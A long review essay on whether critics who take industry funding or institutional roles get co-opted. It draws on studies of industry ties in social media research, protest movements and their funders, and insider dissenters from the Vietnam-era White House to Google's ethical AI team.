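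Of 80 academic editors, 34% had had industry ties, as had about 30% of the 82 peer reviewers whose names were public, compared with 21% of authors. Bak-Coleman and colleagues estimated that about 80% of the papers had an author, editor or reviewer with a recent tie. This estimate is reliable only if anonymous reviewers had ties at a similar rate to the few who were named. It also counts a paper if only one of these people had a tie, and having co-written an article with a company employee counted as a tie. Two of the study's four authors belong to a research centre that has received money and computing credits from Microsoft, which they disclosed. The 80% is best read as a measure of contact with industry, and does not show that industry influenced those papers.

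The evidence on topics is more informative. Industry ties were more common than expected in papers on misinformation sharing, less common in papers on platform dynamics, and about as common as expected in other areas. There were nearly twice as many misinformation papers as platform papers, but they received half as many citations each. Industry funding might explain why there is so much work on a subject that other scientists cite less. Such work would suit the companies, since studies of users' mistakes draw attention away from product design. But the companies may have picked researchers who already studied false headlines.

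Access to data may push researchers in the same direction. In their 2025 paper on the risks of industry influence, Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that platforms have given outsiders far more data on what users do than on how recommendation systems select what to show them. Even researchers without company funding have therefore found it easier to study users.

The 2025 paper also gives an example of how a company's involvement might affect results. Meta's researchers had used a lenient statistical threshold (*p* below 0.1) in a study that found benefits for users' well-being. In a later collaboration with academics on the 2020 American election, people who stopped using the platform cast 2.6% fewer votes for Donald Trump. The result had a *p* value of 0.015, but after the researchers corrected for having tested many outcomes, it rose to 0.076, above the usual cut-off of 0.05, and they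 reported no significant effect. The correction was good practice, and the objection is to the different standard in the earlier study. But a few examples picked out by critics can't show that companies do this systematically. Showing that would require comparing studies of the same question under different sponsors, as Oostrom did with drugs. This is very difficult with platforms, because usually only the company and its chosen partners can run the experiment.

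### What collaboration brings

The same difficulty is the best argument for working with companies. Bak-Coleman and colleagues, among the sharpest critics of industry influence, oppose a complete separation. They accept that collaboration gives academics data they could not otherwise get and helps academic ideas reach products and policies. In medicine, where a late-stage trial costs $35 million on average and industry funds about 70% of trials, refusing company money would leave much less evidence about drugs.

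Supporters also say that industry money makes researchers more productive and their work more relevant. Aitken and colleagues cite a 2005 study by Gulbrandsen and Smeby, which found that academics with industry funding published more and said the funding let them pursue newer and more interesting topics. The social media papers with industry ties received about twice as much attention from other scientists, policy makers and the press as the others did. These comparisons have the same weakness as those that critics use, because companies may choose researchers who are already productive and well known, in which case the funding explains less of the difference.

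Compulsory registration may reduce bias without ending industry funding, since the sponsorship effect in drug trials shrank after it was introduced. Registration is harder to enforce when the company owns the data, because the company can look at the results privately before proposing a study. The collaboration on the 2020 election registered its plans in advance. But according to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, Meta introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content around the time of the research, and the published papers did not mention them. In an earlier data-sharing project, academics waited almost two years for Meta's data, which they could not check against any other source. They had published several papers before anyone discovered that a large share of users was missing.

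## Studies of protest movements and campaign groups that took money or seats

Studies of protest movements are more useful for judging whether working with an institution helps people change it, because movements make their demands in public and sociologists can check years later what the movements won. Comparing sponsored research with independent research can show only whether the researchers reach different conclusions.

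### Gamson's 53 groups

In *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), William Gamson examined 53 American groups, chosen at random from the hundreds that had challenged some authority between 1800 and 1945. He asked whether each group's opponents came to accept it as a legitimate spokesman, and whether the people it spoke for gained what it had sought. Giugni (1994), in *The outcomes of social movements*, lists the four possible combinations of answers as full response, pre-emption, co-optation and collapse.

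| | Gained new advantages | Gained none |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent accepted the group | Full response: 20 (38%) | Co-optation: 5 (9%) |
| Opponent did not accept it | Pre-emption: 6 (11%) | Collapse: 22 (42%) |

Pre-emption means that the opponent grants some of what a group demanded but refuses to deal with the group itself. Co-optation here means that the opponent accepts the group but the group wins no new advantages, which is a narrower definition than Selznick's. The textbook chapter *The Outcomes of Social Movements* reports that 58% of the groups won acceptance, new advantages or both, while Fuller reports that 49% won new advantages. The five co-opted groups, which won only acceptance, account for the difference.

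In the table, 20 of the 25 groups whose opponents accepted them (80%) also made gains, compared with 6 of the other 28 (21%). A group's strength could explain both acceptance and gains, because opponents have to talk to a group that can force concessions. The sample also contained many trade unions, which is one of the critics' complaints that Giugni lists. An employer who recognises a union usually goes on to sign a pay agreement, so acceptance and gains tend to come together for unions. The two are much less closely linked for a scientist on an advisory board.

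The 9% figure for co-optation probably understates the risk, because a group that dropped most of its demands in return for a modest concession would count as a success. The figure is also imprecise, since it rests on only five co-opted groups. If the sample was random, the 95% confidence interval for the share of co-opted groups runs from about 3% to 21%.

Gamson published his full dataset, and other sociologists soon reanalysed it. He had found that centralised, bureaucratic groups succeeded more often. By bureaucratic he meant that a group had a written constitution, a list of members and at least three internal levels. In 1981, Mirowsky and Ross found that these features helped groups win acceptance but not new advantages. *The Outcomes of Social Movements* suggests that such groups have an identifiable leader for the other side to talk to. If so, a group can make itself easier to consult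 without becoming any better able to win concessions.

Other results are less settled. Steedly and Foley (1979) used more advanced statistics in *The success of protest groups* and found that groups with many strong allies did better, while those that threatened to replace or destroy an established group usually failed. In 1980, Jack Goldstone made what Giugni considers the strongest challenge, arguing that organisation and tactics had no effect and that groups succeeded when a national crisis gave them an opening. If he was right, whether a group accepts a seat may matter much less than when it does. In 1992, Frey and colleagues reran the analysis on three versions of the sample, one of which included Goldstone's changes. They still found that groups were more likely to fail if they were split internally or aimed to displace an opponent.

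Critics who want an institution to reform have historically been more likely to succeed than critics who want it gone, partly because they ask for less.

In Williams, Gamson and Tilly (1981), *Three Perspectives on Three Books*, Gamson complained that readers had taken his book to show that violence works. Groups that fought back had done slightly better than average, and groups that suffered attacks passively had all failed. But he thought groups fought because they were already making progress and felt confident. An invitation to negotiate could likewise be a result of success rather than its cause.

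### How the courts absorbed community mediation

Gamson's table records where each group ended up, but not how it got there. *A Stage Model of Social Movement Co-optation* (Coy and Hedeen, 2005) traces the process in one movement, community mediation, over about 25 years. The movement took off in the United States in the late 1970s. Volunteers helped neighbours, or a landlord and a tenant, reach their own agreement without a judge. The movement's founders thought the courts were slow, expensive and unresponsive. They also wanted local people to control how their communities dealt with conflict, and some hoped this would lead to greater social justice.

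Coy and Hedeen's model has four stages, each with several steps. In the first, activists point out a failing in the courts, and the courts, which have long lists of minor cases, take an interest. In the second, the courts adopt the movement's language and techniques and start offering mediation themselves. In the third, they absorb the movement's people and programmes, for instance when a centre comes to depend on judges for its cases. In the fourth, the movement's goals change, and the courts' rules shape how mediators work. A centre that set out to teach neighbours to govern themselves may end up measuring its success by how many cases it kept away from a judge.

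Co-optation can happen even when everyone acts in good faith. A centre that accepts court referrals can help more people, and each later step is easy to defend once the centre has staff to pay.

By the early 2000s, the movement depended heavily on the courts. *State of Knowledge*, a review of the field, cites Hedeen's finding that courts referred the vast majority of the centres' cases. He warned that "form follows funding", and that centres tend to adopt the courts' values as courts provide more of their money. But he also found that centres protected their independence and neutrality. Some people in the field see close ties with the courts as its greatest promise. Many centres have several funders and boards that represent their communities broadly, and court money keeps some centres open.

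Whether this counts as co-optation depends on which of the founders' aims one considers. The courts now send to mediation people they would once have sent to trial. That is a success for anyone who mainly wanted a cheaper and gentler way to settle disputes, but those who wanted local control did not get it.

These aims had existed side by side from early on. *Ideological Production* (1988), by Christine Harrington and Sally Engle Merry, distinguishes three within the movement: providing a service, transforming society and helping individuals to grow. It describes the making of community mediation as "a subtle transformation of language, personnel, and procedure". This suggests that the part of the movement that had always wanted to provide a service may have grown because the courts paid for it, rather than because the movement changed its aims. The process would then resemble the industrial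 selection of cardiologists.

A stage model built from one movement can't distinguish between these accounts. It may also make the path look more inevitable than it is, because it includes little about movements that stopped at an early stage or turned back. Activists can use it as a list of warning signs, such as an opponent starting to use the movement's vocabulary, which they can notice well before anyone's goals have changed.

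### A soft drinks company and a toxic waste site

In *Subject to Negotiation*, published in 2008, the sociologist Alexa Trumpy defined corporate co-optation as a company's ability to bring a challenging group's interests into line with its own goals. Gamson would look at whether the group had made gains, but Trumpy's definition emphasizes what the group wants. It can apply even when the company makes real concessions, provided that the group has come to want what suits the company.

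Negotiation makes such a change likely because it shifts the discussion from whether a company should act to how quickly it can. Campaigners who began by demanding that a company stop using a chemical are soon discussing how many machines it can replace by which year. They learn about suppliers and costs, some of which are real obstacles. They also gain a stake in the deal, since it is partly their achievement.

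Trumpy studied Greenpeace's campaign against Coca-Cola over hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), the powerful greenhouse gases in its coolers and vending machines. The campaign began around the 2000 Sydney Olympics, which Coca-Cola sponsored. *Chilling with Greenpeace, From the Inside Out* (Hartman and Stafford, 2006) describes how Greenpeace both cooperated with and confronted the Games' corporate sponsors. According to the Commons Library's *Greenpeace pressures Coca-Cola to phase out HFC refrigeration for Olympic Games*, the campaigners won several of their goals, then kept pressing the company to set a date for phasing out HFCs completely. In June 2004, Coca-Cola, Unilever and McDonald's joined Greenpeace and the United Nations Environment Programme at a conference on natural refrigerants in Brussels.

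Coca-Cola set the date in December 2009, after Trumpy's study. In a joint press release with Greenpeace (2009), it promised that all its new coolers and vending machines would be free of HFCs by 2015. The announcement came days before the United Nations climate summit in Copenhagen, so Coca-Cola got well-timed, favourable publicity with an environmental group's name attached. The promise was not yet a change in conduct, but it was specific enough for anyone to check whether Coca-Cola kept it.

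This hardly looks like co-optation in Gamson's sense, since Greenpeace won much of what it asked for. Trumpy's definition is harder to apply because it requires knowing what Greenpeace would have demanded if it had never met with the company. A group that works with a company on one problem might go easy on it over others. Greenpeace's campaign against Coca-Cola over plastic bottles, under way by 2017, suggests that it did not go easy for long. Greenpeace had also kept an important safeguard, its policy of refusing money from companies, so Coca-Cola had no funding to withdraw if it ended the meetings.

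Co-optation can also fail outright. *Toxic Waste Siting and Community Resistance* (Murphree, Wright and Ebaugh, 1996) examines an attempt to win over local opponents of a toxic waste facility. It divides co-optation into three activities: steering objectors into official procedures, giving them a part in the discussions, and trying to control which issues get attention. All three are standard methods of public consultation, and an honest planner would use the first two. In this case, the residents went on resisting.

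Such residents may have to live beside a waste site, and they face the same danger whether or not they take a seat on the committee, which brings them no career. Researchers who join an institution gain a salary and colleagues there, while the harm they feared may fall mostly on other people. The residents' case shows that co-optation is not automatic, but it offers limited reassurance to critics who would depend on the institution for their livelihood.

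Co-optation may also be incomplete because an institution that invites critics for their credibility loses some of the benefit if they visibly stop criticising. It may then tolerate a good deal of dissent, at least on matters where dissent does it little harm. So a critic's continued complaints are weaker evidence of independence than they seem, unless some of them concern things the institution would find hard to change.

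### Whether donors lead movements or follow them

In *Poor People's Movements* (1977), Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward examined protest during the Depression, the civil rights movement and the campaign for welfare rights. They argued that poor people win concessions by disrupting institutions that depend on them, through strikes, sit-ins and refusals to pay rent. In their account, leaders often try to build permanent organisations instead, and these need money. Elites will supply it, but only as long as the organisation helps to calm unrest.

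*The Outcomes of Social Movements* adds an example from its author's time in a peace group. The group's only employee spent the vast majority of his time raising money, most of which paid his salary. Fundraising can therefore take up most of a group's staff time even if donors impose no conditions.

In *Channeling Black Insurgency* (1986), Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert tested whether elite foundations had created the civil rights movement or steered it from the start. They compared the timing of foundation grants to Black civil rights groups with the movement's own activity from the 1950s onwards. They found that the grants were mostly a reaction to protest that Black communities had already organised. The money went mainly to moderate groups with professional staff, such as lawyers and lobbyists.

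Channelling means steering a movement by funding its moderate groups or its less threatening aims. Donors can still affect a movement when they react late. Suppose that a movement's moderate and militant wings each have an income of 100. Protests alarm wealthy donors, who give another 100, of which 90 goes to the moderates. The moderates now have 190 out of 300, or 63% of the movement's money, although neither wing has changed its views and the militants have more than before.

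The example doesn't show whether the shift did any harm. Jenkins and Eckert thought that professional groups helped secure and enforce what the protests had won, and *The Outcomes of Social Movements* draws the same lesson from several studies. After a law has passed, someone has to bring the lawsuits to enforce it. The decline of mass protest in the late 1960s also has other explanations, including the movement's victories over legal segregation and its disagreements over what to do next. A time series for one movement can show whether the grants or the protests came first, but not how long the protests would have lasted without the grants.

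In *The Price of Civil Rights* (2019), Megan Ming Francis used archival records to study the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) and one of its donors, the Garland Fund, a left-wing foundation that Charles Garland set up in 1922 with an inheritance he didn't want. In the 1910s and 1920s, the NAACP focused on fighting lynching and mob violence. Francis argues that the fund used its money to push the organisation towards education, and so towards the legal campaign against segregated schools that ended in the Supreme Court's ruling in *Brown v. Board of Education* in 1954. She calls this movement capture, a process in which private funders use their leverage to shape the agenda of a civil rights group that needs the money.

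The fund's directors were on the NAACP's side and did not want to protect segregation or lynching. A sympathetic donor can still decide which of a movement's aims to pay lawyers to pursue, and the movement may find this harder to resist than a bribe from an enemy. The campaign's success doesn't refute Francis's complaint, which is about the work on racial violence that the NAACP might otherwise have done.

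But the NAACP had its own reasons to look for another strategy. Its main hope against lynching had been a federal law, and in 1922 southern senators blocked the Dyer bill with a filibuster. James Weldon Johnson, who led the organisation through the 1920s, also sat on the fund's board, so the donor's wishes are hard to separate from the recipient's. Nor did the NAACP abandon the issue, as it lobbied for another anti-lynching bill in the mid-1930s. Letters and minutes can show that a funder pressed for a change and that the change followed. They are much better evidence than a list of grants, but they can't show what the organisation's leaders would have chosen if the same money had come without advice.

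The largest study of this kind, *Hall of Mirrors* (2021), concerns large companies and the nonprofits their charitable foundations fund. When an American federal agency drafts a regulation, it has to invite public comments, and charities and other nonprofits often respond alongside the companies affected. Marianne Bertrand, Matilde Bombardini and colleagues asked whether these comments were as independent as they looked. They matched the grants that the foundations have to list on tax forms with comments that companies and nonprofits had submitted on federal rules between 2003 and 2015.

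Shortly after a company's foundation gave money to a nonprofit, the nonprofit became more likely to comment on the same rules as the company. Its comments were also more similar in content to the company's than other nonprofits' comments on the same rule were. When a company's recent grantees had commented on a rule, the agency's discussion of the final rule more closely resembled what the company had written.

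Another explanation is that companies give to nonprofits that already agree with them. Long-standing agreement alone would not explain a change just after a gift, but a company might give when a subject that interests both of them is about to come before a regulator. Or the gift might pay for the staff time a nonprofit needs to state an opinion it has always held. The regulator would then hear more from nonprofits that agree with the company, even though nobody's opinion had changed. Holman and Bruner's model predicts something similar for science.

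The similarity between the comments is harder to dismiss. Grantees' comments were compared with those of other nonprofits writing about the same rule, so the similarity is more than the vocabulary any two organisations would share when arguing about the same clause. It suggests that grantees had either talked to the company or resembled it more closely than the other nonprofits did. The result for the agencies is the weakest evidence of influence, since a regulator might agree with the company and its grantees because they were right. Even so, an official who doesn't know about the grant will treat the two comments as independent when they may be only partly so. Disclosure could help more here than it did in the coin-jar experiment, because officials could group the comments by funder.

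Movements can partly protect themselves by raising money from the people they represent. Marshall Ganz studied the United Farm Workers, a union of mostly Mexican and Mexican-American farm labourers, and argued that leaders make better strategic decisions when they have to answer to their constituency, which is more likely if members provide at least part of the budget. Labourers who paid dues could object when their leaders strayed from their interests. Researchers who study a powerful institution seldom have such a constituency, since the people they hope to protect may not know the researchers exist.

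### Whether radical outsiders help moderate insiders

Moderate groups may get some of their money and seats because of radicals who would refuse both. Sociologists use the term "radical flank effect" for the way the presence of radicals changes how others treat the moderates in the same movement. *The Outcomes of Social Movements* describes three ways this effect can help moderates: the institution prefers to negotiate with them, outside donors give them more money, and they begin to ask for more.

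Herbert Haines found evidence that radical groups affected moderates' funding in *Black Radicalization and the Funding of Civil Rights* (1984), which examined the outside income of the main Black organisations from 1957 to 1970. White donors gave more to the moderates as some groups grew more radical and riots broke out in American cities. The usual example is the NAACP, which white authorities in the Deep South had treated as dangerously radical and driven underground in the 1950s. It looked moderate by comparison after younger groups took up sit-ins and other direct action in the early 1960s, and *The Outcomes of Social Movements* reports that contributions to it rose tenfold over the next several years. The NAACP's own goals became more ambitious over the same period.

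The timing fits, but the civil rights movement was winning national sympathy, and donors might have given more to its best-known organisation even if no one had rioted. Haines also describes much the same flow of money as Jenkins and Eckert. It can be both a radical flank effect, as a moderate may call it, and channelling, as a radical may call it. The Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee and the Congress of Racial Equality, which had organised much of the riskiest protest, lost much of their white support after they embraced Black Power in 1966.

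Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg used experiments to avoid the problem of timing. Their 2022 paper, *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, reports two online studies with 2,772 participants, one about animal rights and the other about climate change. Participants read about a moderate group, described the same way to everyone, and another group in the same movement. The researchers varied whether this other group was radical in its agenda or its tactics, such as destroying property.

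In one experiment, people supported a moderate group more when another group used radical tactics, but not when that group had only a radical agenda. The radical tactics seem to have made the moderate group look less radical by contrast, which led participants to identify with it more. Participants were randomly assigned what to read, so a general rise in sympathy for the cause can't explain the result.

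The participants were members of the public giving their opinion of groups they had just read about. They had no budget to defend or seat to offer, and a manager whose building has been vandalised may react differently. The studies also measured support for the moderate group, which is easier to win than a change in what an institution does. Radical tactics could make the moderate group more popular by comparison and still harden officials against the whole cause.

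Evidence on how officials respond to disruptive protest is mixed. *The Outcomes of Social Movements* cites McAdam and Su's study of protests against the Vietnam War, which found that after demonstrators used violence, Congress cast more votes for peace but held fewer votes on the war overall. Members of Congress seem to have moved towards the protesters' position while avoiding the subject. Schumaker examined 212 protests aimed at American public officials between 1960 and 1971 and found that disruption worked better when people outside the dispute were uninvolved or unsympathetic, and worse when the protesters already had supporters who might take offence.

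Cress and Snow's study of fifteen groups campaigning for homeless people bears most closely on the choice between working inside an institution and pressing it from outside. Some of the successful groups disrupted public life and had allies on the city council. The other successful groups avoided disruption, but worked in cities that already had a record of responding to homelessness. Where a group had both council allies and a responsive city, its tactics made no difference. Fifteen groups are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern makes sense. Protesters can make a problem urgent, and an ally on the council can then propose a specific response. In a city without a record of responding, the ally may struggle to win support until people protest. The same could be true of safety staff at an AI company.

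## Critics inside governments and technology companies: case histories

A city councillor who agrees with protesters can say so in public and vote with them, but most critics inside a government department or a company can do neither. They have to persuade their superiors in private, keep quiet, or break ranks. Histories of individual critics describe these choices in much more detail than studies of movements do, though each history covers only a few people.

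### Doubters in the Johnson administration

James Thomson was an East Asia specialist at the State Department and the White House from 1961 to 1966, as the United States moved from limited involvement in Vietnam to a full-scale war. In *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (1968), he asked what had happened to the officials who had doubts. Some experts had lost their jobs in the anti-communist purges of the 1950s, and senior generalists excluded others as the subject became more sensitive. But doubters remained, and Thomson thought their colleagues had neutralised them by making them feel at home. He called this the domestication of dissenters. It suited the dissenters, who wanted to stay, and it eased the consciences of everyone else.

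Thomson's main example was George Ball, the second-ranking official at the State Department. Once Ball began to express doubts about the war, his colleagues encouraged him to become the official devil's advocate on Vietnam. They asked him to speak at intervals as the war escalated, but the policy didn't change. Thomson assumed that Ball felt he had fought for what was right, and that the others felt they had given the case against the war a full hearing.

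Bill Moyers, an aide to President Johnson, received similar treatment. Johnson reportedly greeted him at meetings with "Well, here comes Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Thomson's own boss at the White House called him his "favorite dove", and Thomson admitted that this gave him a considerable sense of dignity and acceptance.

Thomson conceded that matters might have got worse faster if Ball had kept silent or left before the autumn of 1966. If Ball delayed some of the escalation, he may have saved lives, which would matter far more than his colleagues' warm treatment of him. No one can know how the war would have gone without him. Ball disliked being called the devil's advocate. In his memoirs he wrote that Johnson used the label to hide a real disagreement from outsiders, and that his opposition had never been an exercise.

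Thomson's other mechanism, the effectiveness trap, keeps people from speaking at all. Officials fear losing their "effectiveness", a mixture of training, style and connections, if they object too often. Even senior men with wealth and secure reputations stayed silent to keep their connection with power. Resigning was harder than in a parliamentary system, because an American official has no seat in the legislature to return to.

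The administration also used its doubters to soothe outside critics. A colleague of Thomson's, who had worked on Indochina since 1954 and doubted the policy, spent three-quarters of his working days on public relations, drafting replies to important critics and meeting delegations of Quakers, clergymen and academics. Thomson himself received the Women's Strike for Peace. They were under orders to keep such people away from busy policymakers, most of whom had no doubts. Thomson also had to prepare a White House pamphlet called *Why Vietnam*, and argued unsuccessfully for a question mark after the title.

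This may have done more harm than the private meetings. Because the official was thoughtful and sincerely shared their worries, visitors could reasonably conclude that the government was listening, and might protest less.

Some officials who doubted the Vietnam War helped to widen it. In late 1964 and early 1965, State Department planners who opposed bombing North Vietnam proposed sending ground troops to the South instead, as something to bargain with. Others, who dreaded a land war, wanted to bomb the North to force early negotiations. By the end of 1965 the United States was bombing the North and had ground troops in the South, but there were no negotiations.

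Much the same thing happened to a group of prominent scientists in Jason, a body of academic defence consultants, who wrote a secret report in the summer of 1966 arguing that the bombing was ineffective. *The Advisor's Dilemma*, a chapter of *Advice and Dissent* (1974) by the physicists Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel, describes what followed. The report seems to have influenced Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, who sent its conclusions to Johnson but failed to persuade him. The scientists had endorsed an electronically monitored barrier along South Vietnam's northern border as a better alternative to bombing. The government partly adopted the proposal but went on bombing as well. One of the study's leaders resigned from all his advisory posts and told Primack and von Hippel that he had been "a dupe".

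Thomson is a good witness to what his colleagues said and did, but a weaker one to their motives. He wrote soon after leaving, in the middle of the war, and was also explaining his own conduct. He gave many other causes for the disaster, including exhausted officials, wishful thinking, and leaders whose reputations depended on having been right, so dissenters might still have lost even with more freedom to speak.

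### Garwin and the supersonic transport

Richard Garwin, a physicist at IBM, advised the White House in the same years and handled a similar conflict very differently. The government was paying to develop a supersonic transport (SST), an airliner that would fly faster than sound. *The Supersonic Transport*, another chapter of Primack and von Hippel's book, traces the project from President Kennedy's commitment in 1963 to its end in 1971, after it had cost nearly a billion dollars.

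Kennedy had asked for a 350,000-pound aircraft that was no noisier at airports than existing jets. He had also set limits on its sonic boom, the shock wave that people on the ground hear as an explosion. The design grew to 750,000 pounds. The original proposal had compared a boom of 2.5 pounds per square foot to thunder or an explosion at close range, but the design's expected boom rose to 3.5 during acceleration.

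President Nixon commissioned two reviews in 1969. Garwin chaired one, by a panel of outside technical experts, which recommended ending the development contracts and government support for the prototype. The other, by senior officials, was also unfavourable. Nixon went ahead anyway that September, and the administration tried to keep both reviews secret.

The President's science adviser, Lee DuBridge, then went from opposing the project to defending it, a clear case of co-optation. In March 1969 DuBridge had written that the government shouldn't subsidise a device with "neither commercial attractiveness nor public acceptance". In April 1970 he told Senator William Proxmire that he now shared the President's faith that American industry would solve the problems. He told another critic of the project, "Congressman, I am a soldier." He justified the change by saying that the President had a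 broader view, a reason that could be given for agreeing with almost any presidential decision.

Garwin testified against the SST before several congressional committees. He described how the Federal Aviation Administration had eased its specifications each time Boeing failed to meet them. He also said the aircraft would make as much airport noise as 50 jumbo jets taking off together. He compared the SST's 125 decibels, on a scale adjusted for how people perceive noise, with the 108 allowed for ordinary jets. Every 10 decibels means ten times the sound power, so a difference of 17 means 10^1.7, or about 50, times the power. The Transportation Department disputed the comparison, but the technical witnesses agreed with him.

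He then wrote to newspapers, appeared on television and visited members of Congress. The House had approved funding by 176 votes to 172 in May 1970. The Senate rejected it 52 to 41 that December, and both houses agreed to end the project the following March.

Garwin deserves only part of the credit. William Shurcliff, a physicist with no inside information, had founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom in 1967 and ran it in his spare time. He sent out press releases, maps of where the booms would fall, and newsletters to some 4,000 members. Primack and von Hippel thought he did more than anyone to make supersonic flights over the United States impossible. Suisman, in *The Great Boomdoggle*, likewise attributes the defeat mainly to the opposition movement and public alarm about sonic booms. Congress withdrew its support largely because money was tight and it had other priorities,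 though Primack and von Hippel say expert testimony was decisive.

### What allowed Garwin to speak

Garwin was a part-time adviser, and his living didn't depend on the White House. When he joined IBM in 1952, as he recalls in *Physicists and Effective Public Policy* (2012), his contract let him spend a third of his time on government work and barred IBM from access to its substance. The arrangement lasted until he retired more than 40 years later. DuBridge, by contrast, was a full-time assistant to the President. Jerome Wiesner, who had held the same post under Kennedy, said in a 1971 discussion reprinted in The Harvard Crimson's *Presidential Advisors* that full-time staff who wanted to fight a policy should quit, but that the country suffered if outside advisers had to keep silent. He added that people had criticised Garwin for testifying and that many still thought it bad taste for advisers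 to debate in public.

A government salary doesn't always silence a critic. Russell Train was a full-time official, the chairman of the government's Council on Environmental Quality, when he gave damaging testimony that a fleet of supersonic transports might harm the ozone layer. Nixon later put him in charge of the Environmental Protection Agency.

Congress also gave Garwin a legitimate way to speak. He testified because committees invited him, after DuBridge had mentioned his panel's report in public. The report stayed secret until long after the debate, so he made the technical case without releasing it. In *Experience with the President's Science Advisory Committee* (2012), he recalls that he and several colleagues on that committee also opposed missile defence, and asked DuBridge whether they should resign before testifying. DuBridge consulted the President and told them not to resign,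 because Congress ought to hear their personal views.

Finally, Garwin was hard to dismiss as an enemy of the government. He had drawn up the design for the first full-scale test of a hydrogen bomb and had spent years advising on military aircraft. He objected to particular projects. A researcher who thinks an AI company shouldn't be building its main product disagrees with the company more fundamentally, and managers may find that harder to tolerate.

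Garwin remained influential after speaking out. John Holdren, who became President Obama's science adviser, remembered him in *Advising national governments* (2025) as relentlessly candid and as an influential adviser to several governments. But his candour may have harmed his colleagues. Nixon abolished the President's Science Advisory Committee in early 1973. Garwin thinks that conflict over missile defence probably contributed, and says that White House staff were undoubtedly unhappy with his SST testimony. *Scientists and the Ethics of Cold War Weapons Research* also attributes the closure to the public disaffection of some leading scientists. The closure was a serious loss because the committee had given presidents advice independent of the agencies that wanted money for their own projects. Advisers had reason to fear that they would lose access if they dissented publicly.

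Primack and von Hippel accept that an adviser who speaks out may lose access and that a yes-man may replace them. They reply that people overestimate how effective they will be later. Participants in a real fight often have to cut their hopes by a factor of ten, so an adviser deciding whether to speak out is comparing a realistic estimate of their influence today with an unrealistic estimate of their influence in the future.

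Suppose, using invented figures, that speaking out has a 5% chance of changing today's decision, and that an adviser who stays silent expects a 20% chance of changing each of two later decisions. Silence looks much better, with an expected 0.4 decisions changed against 0.05. But if the later chances turn out to be ten times smaller, silence changes only 0.04 decisions on average, slightly fewer than speaking out. The comparison still depends on how many later decisions there are, so an adviser with a long career ahead could reasonably choose to wait.

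Few advisers have followed Garwin's example and taken their concerns to the public on their own initiative. Primack and von Hippel found only two such cases in their studies. One concerned the supersonic transport (SST), and the other was an article on missile defence that Garwin wrote with the physicist Hans Bethe.

### Open Markets and New America

Barry Lynn, a critic of Google, ran Open Markets, a team studying monopoly power at New America, a Washington think tank. Google, its executive chairman Eric Schmidt and his family's foundation had together given New America more than $21 million since 1999, and Schmidt had chaired the think tank's board until 2016. In June 2017 the European Union fined Google €2.4 billion for favouring its own shopping service in search results. Lynn published a statement praising the decision and urging American regulators to follow it.

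That August, The New York Times reported that Schmidt had told New America's president, Anne-Marie Slaughter, that he was displeased, and that she had then told Lynn his team of about ten had to leave. Lynn said New America had given in to its donor. Slaughter denied that the content of Lynn's work was the reason and said he had repeatedly failed to cooperate with colleagues. Google said it hadn't threatened to withdraw funding over the statement.

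These accounts conflict less than they seem to. The newspaper also quoted a 2016 email in which Slaughter, who was trying to expand New America's relationship with Google, warned Lynn that he was endangering funding for others. She could have worried about losing Google's support without any threat from the company, and she could sincerely have seen a colleague who kept embarrassing a donor as uncooperative. The email is good evidence that she was thinking about funding a year earlier, but it doesn't show how she would have responded to the same behaviour if Google had given nothing.

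The team survived as the independent Open Markets Institute and became better known. Lina Khan, who had worked with Lynn, chaired the Federal Trade Commission from 2021 to 2025. The European Union's highest court upheld the fine in September 2024, a month after an American judge ruled that Google illegally maintained a monopoly in search. The expulsion therefore did little to protect Google. But Lynn's group found other donors quickly, partly because of the publicity, and a less prominent team might have closed.

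### Gebru and Mitchell at Google

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's ethical AI team. Gebru was already well known for her research with Joy Buolamwini on commercial face-analysis systems. According to an essay in the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *The State of AI Ethics Report Volume 4* (2021), Gebru and Buolamwini had drawn attention to how badly these systems handled darker-skinned faces, especially women's.

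In 2020 Gebru and Mitchell wrote a paper with outside academics on the risks of large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots. The paper discussed the energy these models use, the prejudices they absorb from their training text, and people's tendency to assume that fluent text reflects understanding. Google's managers asked Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the Google employees' names. She replied with conditions, including that Google explain who had objected and why, and said she would agree on a date to leave if it couldn't meet them. She also sent colleagues an email criticising the company's treatment of women and minority staff. On 2 December Google told her that it was accepting her resignation immediately.

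Gebru says Google fired her, but Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, said she had resigned. He also said the authors had submitted the paper for internal review only a day before the deadline, and that it ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Members of her team replied that Google often approved papers at similarly short notice. Later that month, Reuters reported that Google had added a review for "sensitive topics" and that in at least three cases it had asked authors not to portray its technology negatively.

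Google's reasons for objecting to the paper matter more than whether Gebru resigned. Missing references are a normal reason to revise a paper, but a weak reason to insist on withdrawing it when the authors could have added them. The additional review suggests that Google cared about the paper's message as well as its scholarship. However, the dispute also involved the email and Gebru's ultimatum, so the paper alone may not have been enough to end her employment.

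Mitchell then used a program to search her own work messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Google locked Mitchell's account in January 2021 and dismissed her the next month, saying she had moved confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. Mitchell said she had been trying to raise concerns about discrimination and Gebru's dismissal. Both accounts could be true, because employees who want to document mistreatment often have to collect records that belong to the employer, which gives the employer a reason to dismiss them.

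Thousands of Google employees and outside researchers signed a protest over Gebru's departure. Google apologised for the distrust it had caused, changed how it handled sensitive departures and research reviews, and said it would double its responsible AI staff. The paper came out in March 2021, and the dispute gave it far more readers than a conference paper usually gets. That December, Gebru founded an independent research institute with money from charitable foundations, while Mitchell joined Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for anyone to download. Both have continued to criticise the industry in public, but they did not stop Google from building much larger language models, which they had warned about.

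### Ethics staff and the product launch

Most ethics staff at technology companies never make the news. Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023) to learn what the daily work is like. Most were current or former ethics staff at companies with about 6,000 to several hundred thousand employees, and four worked in machine learning without an ethics role. The interviews lasted 30 to 70 minutes, and the researchers also spent about 40 hours watching talks, conferences and webinars. One of the four authors worked at Google Research.

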